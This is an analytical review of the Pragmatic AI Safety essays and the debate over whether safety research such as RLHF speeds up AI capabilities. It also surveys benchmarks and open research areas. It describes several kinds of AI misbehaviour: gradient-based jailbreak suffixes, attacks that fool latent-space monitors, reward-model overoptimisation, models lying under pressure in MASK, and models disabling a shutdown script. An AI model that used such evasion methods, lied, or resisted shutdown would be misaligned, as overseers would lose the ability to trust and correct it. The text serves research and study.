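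The Pragmatic AI Safety essays allowed one exception to this rule. If safety research ever became impossible without more capable systems, there would be more reason to accept advances in capabilities as a side effect. But they argued that there was no need to spend years on general capabilities before starting on a safety problem, because so many problems were already open. They also answered the objection that any safety work speeds up AI because companies are more willing to deploy a system they consider safe. They acknowledged this effect but argued that it was very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. The same objection would count against talking about existential risk at all, because that also draws attention to AI.

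### Truthfulness and task preferences

When work on a safety goal would also advance capabilities, Woodside and Hendrycks tried to split the goal into parts. Their main example was truthfulness, which they divided into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model has correct beliefs. A calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. An honest model reports what it believes.

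Suppose a model wrongly believes that a medicine is safe for children. If it tells a parent that the medicine is safe, it is honest but inaccurate. If it calls the medicine dangerous because the maker of a rival medicine told it to, its statement is true but dishonest. More training data might correct the belief, but would not make the model less willing to say whatever the manufacturer wants.

Woodside and Hendrycks counted calibration and honesty as safety goals and accuracy as a capability. They warned that a model trained to seek truth as hard as possible would be a general research assistant that people would probably use to build stronger AI. They had similar doubts about training AI systems to cooperate. Such training might prevent conflicts between the systems, but practice at games in which everyone can gain could also make them better planners.

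The same reasoning led them to reject learning task preferences, the basis of RLHF. In the usual version, the model that predicts people's choices gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another is preferred about 73% of the time, whatever the reason for the preference. Because r goes up in the same way whether people like an answer for its honesty or its cleverness, training pushes the main model towards both.

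Woodside and Hendrycks compared these judgments to the ones companies had collected for years to improve translation, advertising and search. People's preferences about tasks can also be inconsistent or poorly thought out, and they depend so much on the situation that they may be a bad guide in a world transformed by AI. Woodside and Hendrycks recommended machine ethics instead, which teaches models moral principles.

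OpenAI's own figures show that whether RLHF advances capabilities depends heavily on what one counts. In 2022 the company reported that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the average score on a set of exams as 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. By these figures, RLHF would have almost no capabilities externality if one measured only knowledge, but a huge one if one included helpfulness. Either way, RLHF also worsened GPT-4's calibration, which Woodside and Hendrycks considered part of safety, raising its calibration error on a multiple-choice test from 0.007 to 0.074.

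### The risk sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned the rule into a form that researchers could fill in. Their paper *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* reviews ideas from safety engineering, discusses how present research can affect much later systems, and sets out the balance between safety and general capabilities. The form is an attached template called an x-risk sheet, which authors can add to their own papers as an appendix.

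One half of the sheet covers the work's effect on advanced AI. Authors describe how the work reduces existential risk, directly or through effects such as a better safety culture, and what catastrophe it might help prevent. They then tick a box if their results rest on strong theoretical assumptions, if the approach relies on human reliability, or if it lowers performance so much that competition would discourage its use.

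The other half concerns externalities. Its questions include:

- whether the work advances a task that capabilities researchers already study;
- whether it helps with general goals such as prediction, planning or efficiency;
- whether general intelligence strongly predicts how well a person does at the task;
- whether any gain in safety comes only as a consequence of a gain in capabilities.

Authors must also explain how the work could hasten existential risks, so they have to argue briefly against themselves.

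When Hendrycks announced the paper on the Alignment Forum, he described it as one step towards making existential risk a normal subject in mainstream machine learning. The sheets are an easy way to do that, and their questions are more useful than a general statement about benefits to society. Their weakness is that authors fill them in for papers they want published. An author can usually find a reason to leave a box empty, and the form gives reviewers no threshold for rejecting the work. Hendrycks and his colleagues added sheets to several of their later papers, including the one on representation engineering, but the major conferences did not require them.

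### The exchange with Christiano

In January 2023 a LessWrong user posted *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. In the interview, OpenAI's chief executive complained that people describe capabilities and alignment as separate directions, with good researchers working on one and bad researchers on the other. He thought "they're almost the same thing" and that progress on each had helped the other.

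Christiano, one of RLHF's developers, disagreed in the comments. He worried about systems that would try to cause harm, and he thought weaker systems were never going to kill anyone, so making AI smarter sooner did not help. But he also criticised people at the other extreme, who thought safety researchers should avoid anything that improved capabilities. He named robustness and RLHF as the main examples of such work and said that avoiding it "would be a bad idea" because it would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

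Hendrycks replied that researchers did not have to choose, because most work on adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, transparency and honesty had no measurable effect on general capabilities. He agreed that the underlying aim was a better balance of safety to capabilities, but he did not want people to decide case by case whether an externality was worth it. He argued that a large field would do better with the simple aim of keeping externalities as low as possible, because researchers have strong incentives to make models more capable, compete with one another, and are good at finding justifications. As a warning, he cited InstructGPT, which an alignment team had built. He said it had made ChatGPT possible much earlier, and that ChatGPT had pushed Google to compete and brought billions of dollars into the race towards AGI.

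Christiano disputed Hendrycks's list of harmless subjects. He argued that companies hold back many products because machine learning is unreliable, so any robustness method that works in practice will make AI more valuable. He felt even more strongly that work on honesty would do this, since confident false statements were a major obstacle to releasing a chatbot. Interpretability could also help people build better models.

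Hendrycks answered that being valuable is different from being generally capable. He distinguished honesty from truthfulness, as in the fourth essay, and said he could not name a leading model whose accuracy came from interpretability research. He was willing to change his classification if the evidence changed. If adversarial robustness became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, he said, capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should work on something else.

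This makes the rule measurable, but it doesn't fit Hendrycks's example very well. InstructGPT counts as a capabilities advance on the series' list because it follows instructions better. But the harm Hendrycks attributed to it came from a popular product that attracted money and rivals, and a robust or honest system could attract them too. If commercial excitement is the danger, Christiano was right that Hendrycks's proposed measurements would miss much of it.

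Christiano wanted to weigh the two effects against each other. He suggested a formula of roughly this kind:

net value = S − X × C

S is the safety progress, C is the acceleration of capabilities, and X is how much harm each unit of acceleration does. He compared a project with 1 unit of safety and no acceleration to one with 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration, assuming that each unit takes about the same labour. The second project is better whenever 10 − X is greater than 1, which means X is below 9. Someone who tried only to minimize acceleration would choose the first project.

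The same calculation illustrates Hendrycks's worry about self-deception. Suppose X is 2 and a researcher believes the larger project's acceleration is 1, which gives a net value of 8. If the true acceleration is 10, the net value is −10. A strict rule protects against such mistakes but also excludes some good projects. Which policy is better depends on how badly researchers misjudge their own externalities, and neither man had data on that.

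Christiano guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities completely, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. He thought another tenth working directly on capabilities might add only about 3%, because so many people were already doing that work and because computing power matters so much. Another commenter objected that safety researchers had come up with some of the most original ideas in the field, including RLHF. Christiano replied that capabilities research gains more from spending money on larger models than from clever ideas. He thought that when people who cared about safety had accelerated AI, they had mostly done so deliberately, by training GPT-3.

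The two were closer on that kind of work. Christiano did not think anyone should build bigger models sooner to study their dangers, because the same studies would be possible a little later anyway.

### How much RLHF sped things up

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He recalled that before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought expensive human judgments were an impractical way to train AI. They therefore took little interest in the approach's deeper problems, such as a system whose actions have consequences nobody can evaluate, or one that behaves well until it can seize control. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that people would turn to those problems. He planned to move on to more elaborate schemes, including debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

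*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* limits this claim by stating that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment work, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. The essay especially calls for researchers to build small examples of the dangerous behaviour they fear, and to train models to answer correctly where people cannot easily check the answers.

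Christiano thought RLHF had not brought powerful AI much closer, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF as it became more useful. He also thought that holding back such techniques can make later progress more abrupt, because people underestimate the models until somebody adopts the technique. In a separate discussion, he gave an example in which making AI look a year more advanced today might bring the dangerous period forward by only half a year. Safety researchers would then lose a year now but gain half a year close to that period. The gain and the loss cancel out if time close to that period is worth twice as much to them as time now. He did not think they cancelled out by 2023, and judged that faster progress had probably become harmful around the time of GPT-3.

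In a footnote, he guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top 10. He estimated that the work had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, doubted this soon after the release of ChatGPT. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano thought the conversational format and ease of use mattered much more, and that the underlying model had also improved. He added that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built something equally good without RLHF. This didn't persuade Habryka,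 because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if people had warned him about its commercial effects.

The gap narrowed once they worked through the numbers. Habryka estimated that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2–5% of it. Christiano could accept that, and thought it might bring AGI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI. Another commenter considered the investment figures far too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies combined. The $10 billion would then be a fifth of the total, though it would also be harder to attribute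 to one product.

All these figures are guesses about the effect of a release, and RLHF accounted for only part of that effect. Habryka later pointed to better evidence of RLHF's contribution. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, that insulted and threatened some of its users. Another forum member guessed that Microsoft had trained it on good conversations without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF was what made a chatbot good enough for a company to sell. This is a good argument, but it depends on an outsider's guess about the training.

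Critics of Christiano also argued that even a small early push has large effects later, because progress in AI is exponential. The arithmetic does not support this in the simplest case. If capabilities double every T years, then multiplying them by 1 + ε brings every later milestone forward by

T × log₂(1 + ε)

If capabilities double every year, a 1% improvement brings later progress forward by about five days, whether the improvement comes early or late. The effect is larger only if the improvement also changes the rate of growth, for example by persuading companies to invest more for many years. Habryka feared this kind of effect from ChatGPT. It is much harder to estimate than the direct effect of a better training method.

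Avoiding externalities also limits safety research. One participant in the wider debate estimated the harm from externalities at around 1% of the value of the safety work that causes them, and warned that ruling out 30% of safety topics would reduce the field's output by much more than 30%, because everyone would crowd into the remaining topics. On those numbers, a strict rule would lose more value than it protects. But the 1% is an average, and a single product like ChatGPT could account for most of the harm.

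### Testing the safety benchmarks

Hendrycks and many colleagues applied the idea behind the chart to the field's own safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024). They asked whether higher scores reflect anything beyond general progress. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting an improvement in capabilities as an improvement in safety.

They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then combined each model's results into one capabilities score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. This score captured about three quarters of the variation. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are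 the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capabilities. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Woodside and Hendrycks had warned in 2022 that truthfulness includes accuracy, and this result supports them. For calibration, the correlation depended heavily on the measure. The Brier score, a common measure that mixes calibration with accuracy, followed capabilities very closely, while a purer measure of calibration error had a correlation of only about 0.2. More capable models did worse on benchmarks for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons.

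ETHICS, a test of moral judgment that Hendrycks had helped to create, also came out at about 0.8. This is awkward for the series, which had offered machine ethics as an alternative to preference learning with fewer externalities. Larger models evidently learn what people consider right and wrong without much help from ethics researchers. A model that has learned this can still act badly, so the result counts against such tests more than against machine ethics as a whole.

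Ren and colleagues recommended that people who design safety benchmarks report this correlation and prefer benchmarks on which it is low. This is useful for exposing inflated claims. For example, the public learns very little when a company releases a larger model and announces a safety improvement on TruthfulQA.

The method has a serious flaw as a guide to what researchers should work on. The correlation shows that more capable models score higher on a benchmark, but it doesn't measure the externality, which is the effect of safety research on capabilities. Taller children have larger vocabularies because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words does not make the child taller. Likewise, a researcher might raise a safety score with a technique that has no effect on reasoning.

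In the series' own chart, anomaly detection improves with ImageNet accuracy, so a strict preference for uncorrelated benchmarks would count against it. Yet Woodside and Hendrycks used the chart to show that anomaly detection needed more work, because the trend stopped at 88%. A correlation of 0.8 leaves room for this kind of improvement. If the relationship is linear, the capabilities score accounts for 64% (0.8²) of the variation in the safety score, leaving 36% unexplained. Researchers can find out whether a particular method improves safety without improving capabilities only by testing the same model with and without it, not by comparing dozens of different models.

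A low correlation is no proof of relevance either. A test that measured nothing at all would also have a correlation near zero.

### Measuring honesty without accuracy

The clearest attempt to separate a safety goal from capabilities is *The MASK Benchmark*, which Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues, again including Hendrycks, published in 2025. They wanted to measure whether a model lies, regardless of how much it knows.

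Each of their more than 1,500 examples pairs a factual claim with a situation that pressures the model to misstate it. In one, the model does public relations for the Fyre Festival, a failed music event, and a journalist asks whether the organisers cheated their customers. The researchers also ask the model about the same fact several times in neutral settings and, if its answers agree, treat them as its belief. They count an answer given under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts, so a model can be honest about the festival even if it is wrong about it.

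The team tested 30 models. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, and the correlation between honesty and the computing power used in training was about −0.6. No model gave the honest answer in more than 46% of cases, although many evaded the question, which the researchers did not count as lying. Instructing a model to be honest helped somewhat, as did representation engineering, but neither solved the problem.

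Models did well on truthfulness tests but still lied under pressure, and extra computing power made their beliefs more accurate without stopping the lying. These results are good evidence that the distinction from 2022 has practical consequences, since researchers who tracked only TruthfulQA would have seen steady progress and missed the lying.

Some of the lies in the test may not be failures of honesty. The pressure to lie often comes from an instruction to play a role, and a model that defends its client may be doing what a user would expect from an actor or a spokesman. This could explain part of the negative correlation, because larger models are better at following instructions, which the series lists as a general capability. In that case the benchmark would still partly measure a capability, with better instruction-following lowering the score. The team could answer that the journalist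 is misled either way, and that a company should not be able to make a model lie just by giving it a role.

The neutral questions reveal a model's belief only if the model answers them sincerely. A model that told the same lie in every setting would appear honest but mistaken, and this is the kind of deception that most worries alignment researchers. MASK is therefore better at catching a model that lies under pressure than one that intends to deceive all along.

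### RLHF and its successors in 2026

By 2026 it was too late to keep RLHF out of commercial AI, and developers had added several variants. Direct preference optimisation, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, drops the separate scoring model and adjusts the main model directly to make it more likely to produce the answers people chose. In another variant, which Anthropic developed in 2022, an AI system does much of the judging according to written principles. Human preferences remain important where no program can check the result, such as when judging the tone of a conversation or whether to refuse a request.

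The flattering version of GPT-4o showed that Woodside and Hendrycks had been right to distrust preferences. OpenAI explained in 2025 that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Users rated responses by what they liked at the moment, and the model learned to please them. The case also fits Christiano's argument that people would learn more about the faults of RLHF by using it than by reasoning about it in advance.

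The 2023 estimates also omitted RLHF's possible contribution to later reasoning models. Christiano and Habryka argued mainly about ChatGPT and the investment it attracted. But to use RLHF on language models, OpenAI's safety researchers had to build the software and learn the skills for training such models with large-scale reinforcement learning. Companies later used the same kind of training, replacing human preferences with programs that check the model's answers, to make models much better at reasoning. Some of that progress may be a capabilities externality of RLHF, and comparing exam scores before and after RLHF would not have detected it. The delay without RLHF might have been short, though, because DeepMind had plenty of reinforcement learning experts who could have done the same work.

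## The research problems the series recommended

Woodside and Hendrycks claimed that safety researchers could avoid capabilities externalities without running out of problems to work on. In the fifth essay, *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, they supported this claim by listing twelve research areas.

Woodside and Hendrycks used the same template for every area. They described the problem, how solving it might reduce existential risk, what researchers were already doing and what more advanced work could look like. They rated importance, neglectedness and tractability with one to three dots each. They also estimated how much general progress in AI would help with the problem, and how much work on the problem would speed up general progress. Each entry ended with criticisms, not all of which they accepted.

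They grouped the areas much as *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had done, and explained some of the groups with a formula from risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

A town's flood risk depends on the hazard (how high the river rises), its exposure (how many people live beside the river) and its vulnerability (how weak their houses are). In AI, alignment makes the model less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure by catching problems early, and robustness makes systems less vulnerable. Nobody can measure these quantities for an AI catastrophe, so the formula is only a way of sorting the research.

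| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Effect of general AI progress on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment** | | | | |
| Power-averseness | 3 | 3 | 2 | Probably makes it worse |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | Little sign that it helps |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 | Helps |
| Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 | Helps |
| **Robustness** | | | | |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | Barely helps |
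| **Monitoring** | | | | |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 | Helps somewhat |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 | Mixed |
| Trojan horse models | 3 | 2 | 2 | No known effect |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 | Models have become more opaque |
| **Systemic safety** | | | | |
| Cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 | Helps |
| Better decisions by leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 | Helps a little |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | Unclear |

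Nine of the twelve areas received the top rating for importance, so that rating does little to distinguish them. Multiplying each area's three ratings puts power-averseness, honest AI, moral decision-making and cyberdefence in a tie for first place with 18, and transparency last with 3. Woodside and Hendrycks did not do this calculation, and they declined to name one overriding priority because they wanted a diverse portfolio.

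Other experts would have given different marks. Hendrycks recalled in the Alignment Newsletter that when he collected comments on the 2021 paper, some well-informed researchers dismissed alignment problems that others considered the most critical. The neglectedness ratings also depend on how broadly each area is defined. A commenter on the EA Forum questioned the claim that few researchers worked on cooperative AI, citing a count of nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020. Most of those papers probably had little to do with existential risk, but the same is true of the papers on adversarial robustness, which got the lowest mark for neglectedness.

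### Adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model go wrong. In the standard research problem, the attacker starts with a photograph x whose correct label is y, and looks for the change δ that makes the classifier's error L as large as possible:

maximise L(x + δ, y), changing no pixel by more than ε

The limit ε is so small that a person sees no difference. The most common defence, adversarial training, runs this attack during training and teaches the model to classify the altered pictures correctly. In 2022 it still made image classifiers much less accurate on ordinary pictures. No model was as robust as a person even on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits.

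Real attackers don't have to obey the limit. Hendrycks and his co-authors pointed out in 2021 that someone trying to get a picture past a copyright filter can rotate it, and that malware only has to evade the detector, not resemble harmless software. Woodside and Hendrycks wanted more research on attacks that make large changes and on attacks the defender has not foreseen.

They linked this to catastrophe through systems that optimize a learned score. In RLHF, one network rates answers and another is trained to get high ratings, so any error in the first network is an adversarial example that the second could find. If the ratings represented human values and the second network were very powerful, such an error could be disastrous.

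Four months later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large model in place of human judges, trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, and then optimised answers against the smaller ones. Let d be a measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's. When the researchers sampled many answers and kept the one that the small model rated highest, the large model's rating changed roughly as

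true score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score rises, peaks at d = α / 2β and is back where it began at twice that distance, while the small model's rating keeps going up. Larger rating models delayed the decline. This is good evidence for the link between optimisation and adversarial robustness, though it suggests that general progress helps more than the essay allowed.

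It is much less clear that work on photographs would help. Woodside and Hendrycks recommended vision research because attackers can use gradients, which show how a tiny change in each pixel affects the error. They thought these strong attacks would give researchers a preview of more intelligent adversaries, since attacks on text were still weak. But they also listed the criticism that little knowledge seemed to pass between vision and text research.

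The attacks did carry over. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues added a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. They used gradients to shortlist replacements for each piece of the string, tried a batch of them, kept the best and repeated this until the model began to comply. This worked for 99 of 100 harmful requests on Vicuna, an open model. Some strings also worked on commercial models whose internals the attackers could not see, although the success rate against Claude 2 was only about 2%.

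Most of the defences that worked came from elsewhere. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained separate filters on examples that a language model generated from written rules. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a public trial in February 2025, four people still got past all eight levels, one of them with a method that worked on every question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a version that needs much less computation and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

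Academic defences fared worse against independent attackers. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, adapting their method to each. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Carlini had also co-written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

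Highly capable AI systems can still be fooled by an adversary. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that plays better than any person. Amateurs could beat that opponent. The essay was largely right on this point, and the result is a reason to doubt that a superhuman overseer would be hard to fool.

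### Anomaly detection

A classifier that has learned ten kinds of animal will put a photograph of a chair into one of the ten. Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple remedy in 2016, which uses the classifier's own confidence:

anomaly score = 1 − the highest probability it gives to any class

If the classifier gives the chair a 40% chance of being a dog and smaller chances of being anything else, the score is 0.6, and the system can ask a person to look. But networks often assign a high probability to one label even when the object is of a kind missing from their training data. In 2021, Hendrycks and his co-authors reported that detectors for large images still could not reliably recognise random noise as anomalous. The essay said progress was even slower than in adversarial robustness, perhaps because the field was smaller.

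Woodside and Hendrycks hoped that detectors would catch a rogue or deceptive system early enough for people to stop it. A detector could also make a system fall back on cautious behaviour in strange circumstances. They also suggested using detectors to scan hospitals for unfamiliar genetic sequences and to watch for what Bostrom calls black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them.

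These uses require a detector to tell dangerous events from unusual ones, and most unusual events are harmless. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day and one of them is dangerous. A detector that catches 95% of dangerous actions and flags 1% of harmless ones would have an excellent AUROC, but it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one, and staff would soon stop checking them. For about half its alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only one harmless action in a million. A deceptive system would be even harder to detect, because it has reason to behave as ordinarily as possible.

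The essay also listed the objection that detection may come too late: "By the time something is going wrong, we are already dead." Woodside and Hendrycks answered that any serious safety effort needs a way to notice when prevention has failed. They are right about that, but it answers the objection only if people notice the failure while they can still do something about it.

Later results have been discouraging for the standard methods. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argued that popular detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure or its internal features look odd, not whether the input comes from outside the training data. A classifier may be unsure about a blurred photograph of a familiar dog but confident about an unfamiliar animal that resembles a dog.

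Bailey, Serrano and colleagues tested adversarial anomaly detection, which the essay had called especially neglected. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), they attacked monitors that read a language model's internal activity, including anomaly detectors. Against some monitors trained to recognise harmful requests, they reduced the share of requests caught from 100% to zero and still got the model to comply 90% of the time. They could optimise their attacks directly against the monitor, which outside users of a commercial product usually cannot do. But a model trained under such a monitor might learn to evade it in a similar way.

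Companies now monitor their models closely, mostly with filters and probes that look for specific kinds of harm. These raise fewer false alarms than anomaly detectors because they ignore most harmless novelty, but they are poorly suited to finding the unknown dangers that anomaly detection was meant to catch.

### Power-averseness

Power-averseness means training a model to avoid gaining more power than it needs. The first difficulty is to measure power. Alexander Turner and colleagues had offered a definition in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which in simplified form is

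power of a situation = the average, over many possible goals, of the best result an agent could achieve from there

A person with money and friends can pursue more goals than someone locked in a cell, so the first situation has more power. With such a measure, a developer could subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (power gained − power needed)

whenever the agent gains more than it needs, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Woodside and Hendrycks were working on penalties of this general kind when they wrote the essay. They also suggested using other models to predict how much power a task requires before an agent starts.

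For the link to catastrophe, they referred readers to Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith considers systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand how gaining power over people would affect the world. He argues that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that systems which do not seek power in unintended ways may be much harder to build than ones that do. He gave rough probabilities for six steps leading to a catastrophe by 2070, each assuming the earlier ones:

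0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The third number is the chance that building safe systems will be much harder. If research on power-averseness halved it and the other numbers stayed the same, his original total would also halve, to about 2.6%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

But the same argument explains why developers might not use the technique. A company that wants an agent to win customers, or an army that wants one to win a war, will think the agent needs a great deal of power. Woodside and Hendrycks raised this objection themselves, asking, "What military wants this functionality, unless there is international coordination?" They replied only that researchers would have to keep making the methods more resistant to competitive pressure, but technical improvements cannot settle how much power an owner will let an agent have.

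The main research to follow was the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. Pan, Chan and colleagues, including Woodside and Hendrycks, introduced it in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023). They collected 134 text adventures, with more than half a million scenes, in which the player reads a passage and chooses what to do next. They had a language model label the scenes for gains in power, harm to other characters' wellbeing and ethical violations such as deception and theft, after finding it more accurate than the people they had hired. They could then compare how many of a game's goals an agent achieved with how much harm it did on the way.

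An agent trained by RL only to achieve the goals was more power-seeking and did more harm than one that chose at random. The researchers tried two simple remedies: they told language models to behave ethically, and they gave the RL agent an added penalty for harmful choices. Both reduced the harm, but the agents usually achieved fewer goals. The researchers concluded that this trade-off could be improved, and the experiment supports no stronger conclusion. The games are fiction, and some of their authors reward scheming because it makes a good plot. A language model that acts ruthlessly in a game may therefore be following the genre, and good behavior in a game may not carry over to real tasks, such as managing a bank account.

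Experiments have since moved closer to practical settings. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models simple tasks and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they finished. Several leading models sometimes disabled the script, even when told not to interfere. In the worst condition this happened in 97% of runs, though the rate varied greatly with the wording. Resisting a shutdown to finish easy problems is far from trying to take over, but it is the kind of behaviour that the essay was meant to prevent.

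Researchers have far more ways to measure power-seeking than they did in 2022, but they have done much less work on penalising or limiting power itself. The closest thing to such a penalty or limit in a commercial product is Anthropic's written instruction to its Claude models not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways, which appears in the constitution it published for them in January 2026.

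### Machine ethics and the moral parliament

Machine ethics is the attempt to build systems that understand moral considerations and act on them. Woodside and Hendrycks wanted models to learn about wellbeing, friendship, promises, special obligations and other things that moral theories treat as important. A powerful system with badly specified goals could cause a catastrophe, and they thought better goals would make that less likely.

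Because a model can know what is right and still not do it, the essay also proposed an artificial conscience. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues built one for *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), in which agents played 25 text adventures. The agent gives each possible action a a value Q(a), its estimate of the reward that will follow. A second model, trained on moral judgments, estimates the probability m(a) that the action is immoral. Then

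Q′(a) = Q(a) − γ if m(a) is above a threshold, and Q(a) otherwise

and the agent acts on Q′. With a large enough γ, it avoids whatever the conscience condemns. The agents behaved better without scoring worse. However, a capable agent would have a reason to look for actions that the conscience misjudges, so this method depends on adversarial robustness.

It also leaves open whose morality the conscience should represent. Woodside and Hendrycks proposed a moral parliament, an idea that philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had developed for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it seems to be true, and the delegates bargain over what to do.

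Suppose a driver who has promised to take a friend to the airport comes across two injured strangers. The invented scores below show how highly three theories rate each option, and the percentages show how confident the driver is in each theory.

| Option | Consequences (40%) | Duty (35%) | Virtue (25%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive the strangers to hospital | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
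| Keep the promise and drive on | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Wait for an ambulance, then collect the friend late | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.79 |

If the driver followed only the most credible theory, he would break the promise. The compromise has the highest weighted total, although only virtue ethics ranks it first.

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed an automated version. Each delegate has one model that proposes an answer, one that edits the other delegates' answers to suit the delegate's theory, and one that scores the results. Every answer passes through all the delegates, and the answer with the highest weighted total score is chosen. They had time to test only the scoring. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 moral questions and answers with human scores for each of three theories, then asked for scores on 20 new ones. The error was 57.3% lower than that of a baseline.

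The comparison is weak evidence about parliaments, because the baseline models gave a single score without seeing any examples, and the examples alone could account for the improvement. The parliament also picks its winner by a weighted sum of scores, which assumes that 0.7 for duty means as much as 0.7 for virtue. Bargaining was attractive partly because it was supposed to avoid such comparisons between theories. Ouwerx and colleagues themselves list the weighted sum among the rival methods that a parliament should outperform.

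The philosophers Dale and Saad give another reason to use a parliamentary approach, which they recommend in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. They consider the argument that evolution shaped people's moral beliefs for reasons unrelated to whether the beliefs are true. If so, an AI that copies human values may copy mistakes.

The best recent experiment used simulated citizens in place of theories. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues, again including Hendrycks, asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models had more consistent preferences, some of them disturbing, such as valuing lives in some countries above lives in others. The team then trained one model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's political bias fell, including on questions outside the training set. The experiment measured stated choices,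 so it does not show that the model would act on its new preferences.

Any such body would itself have power. Woodside and Hendrycks hoped that a moral parliament could restrain a rogue agent faster than people could, but an institution able to do that could presumably restrain people's other projects too. Whoever sets the weights would also decide the close cases. In the driver's example, if the compromise were unavailable, moving five percentage points of belief from duty to consequences would reverse the decision. The EA Forum worry that AI systems overseeing other AI systems must themselves be aligned is especially serious for a body with this much power.

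The essay listed a similar criticism, that automated moral decisions could reduce people's influence and autonomy. Woodside and Hendrycks answered that a part of the parliament could ask human stakeholders for help when it was uncertain, and that having many theories would make the parliament harder to game. They did not claim that the parliament would solve every problem. Asking for help is a safeguard when the parliament is uncertain, but a parliament that is confidently wrong would not ask. Their answer also gives no one the authority to overrule the parliament. An essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, goes further and makes a case for handing AI systems most high-stakes moral decisions. The dangers it has to address include power grabs and the permanent lock-in of one set of values.

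### Which areas grew, and whether the list was new

Adversarial robustness grew fastest of the four areas, because every company with a chatbot needed defences against people trying to misuse it. Machine ethics also grew, but not quite in the form Woodside and Hendrycks had recommended. Developers write down principles for their models, but few train them on explicit moral theories, and automated moral philosophy remains a small subject. Transparency attracted many researchers despite having the lowest combined rating.

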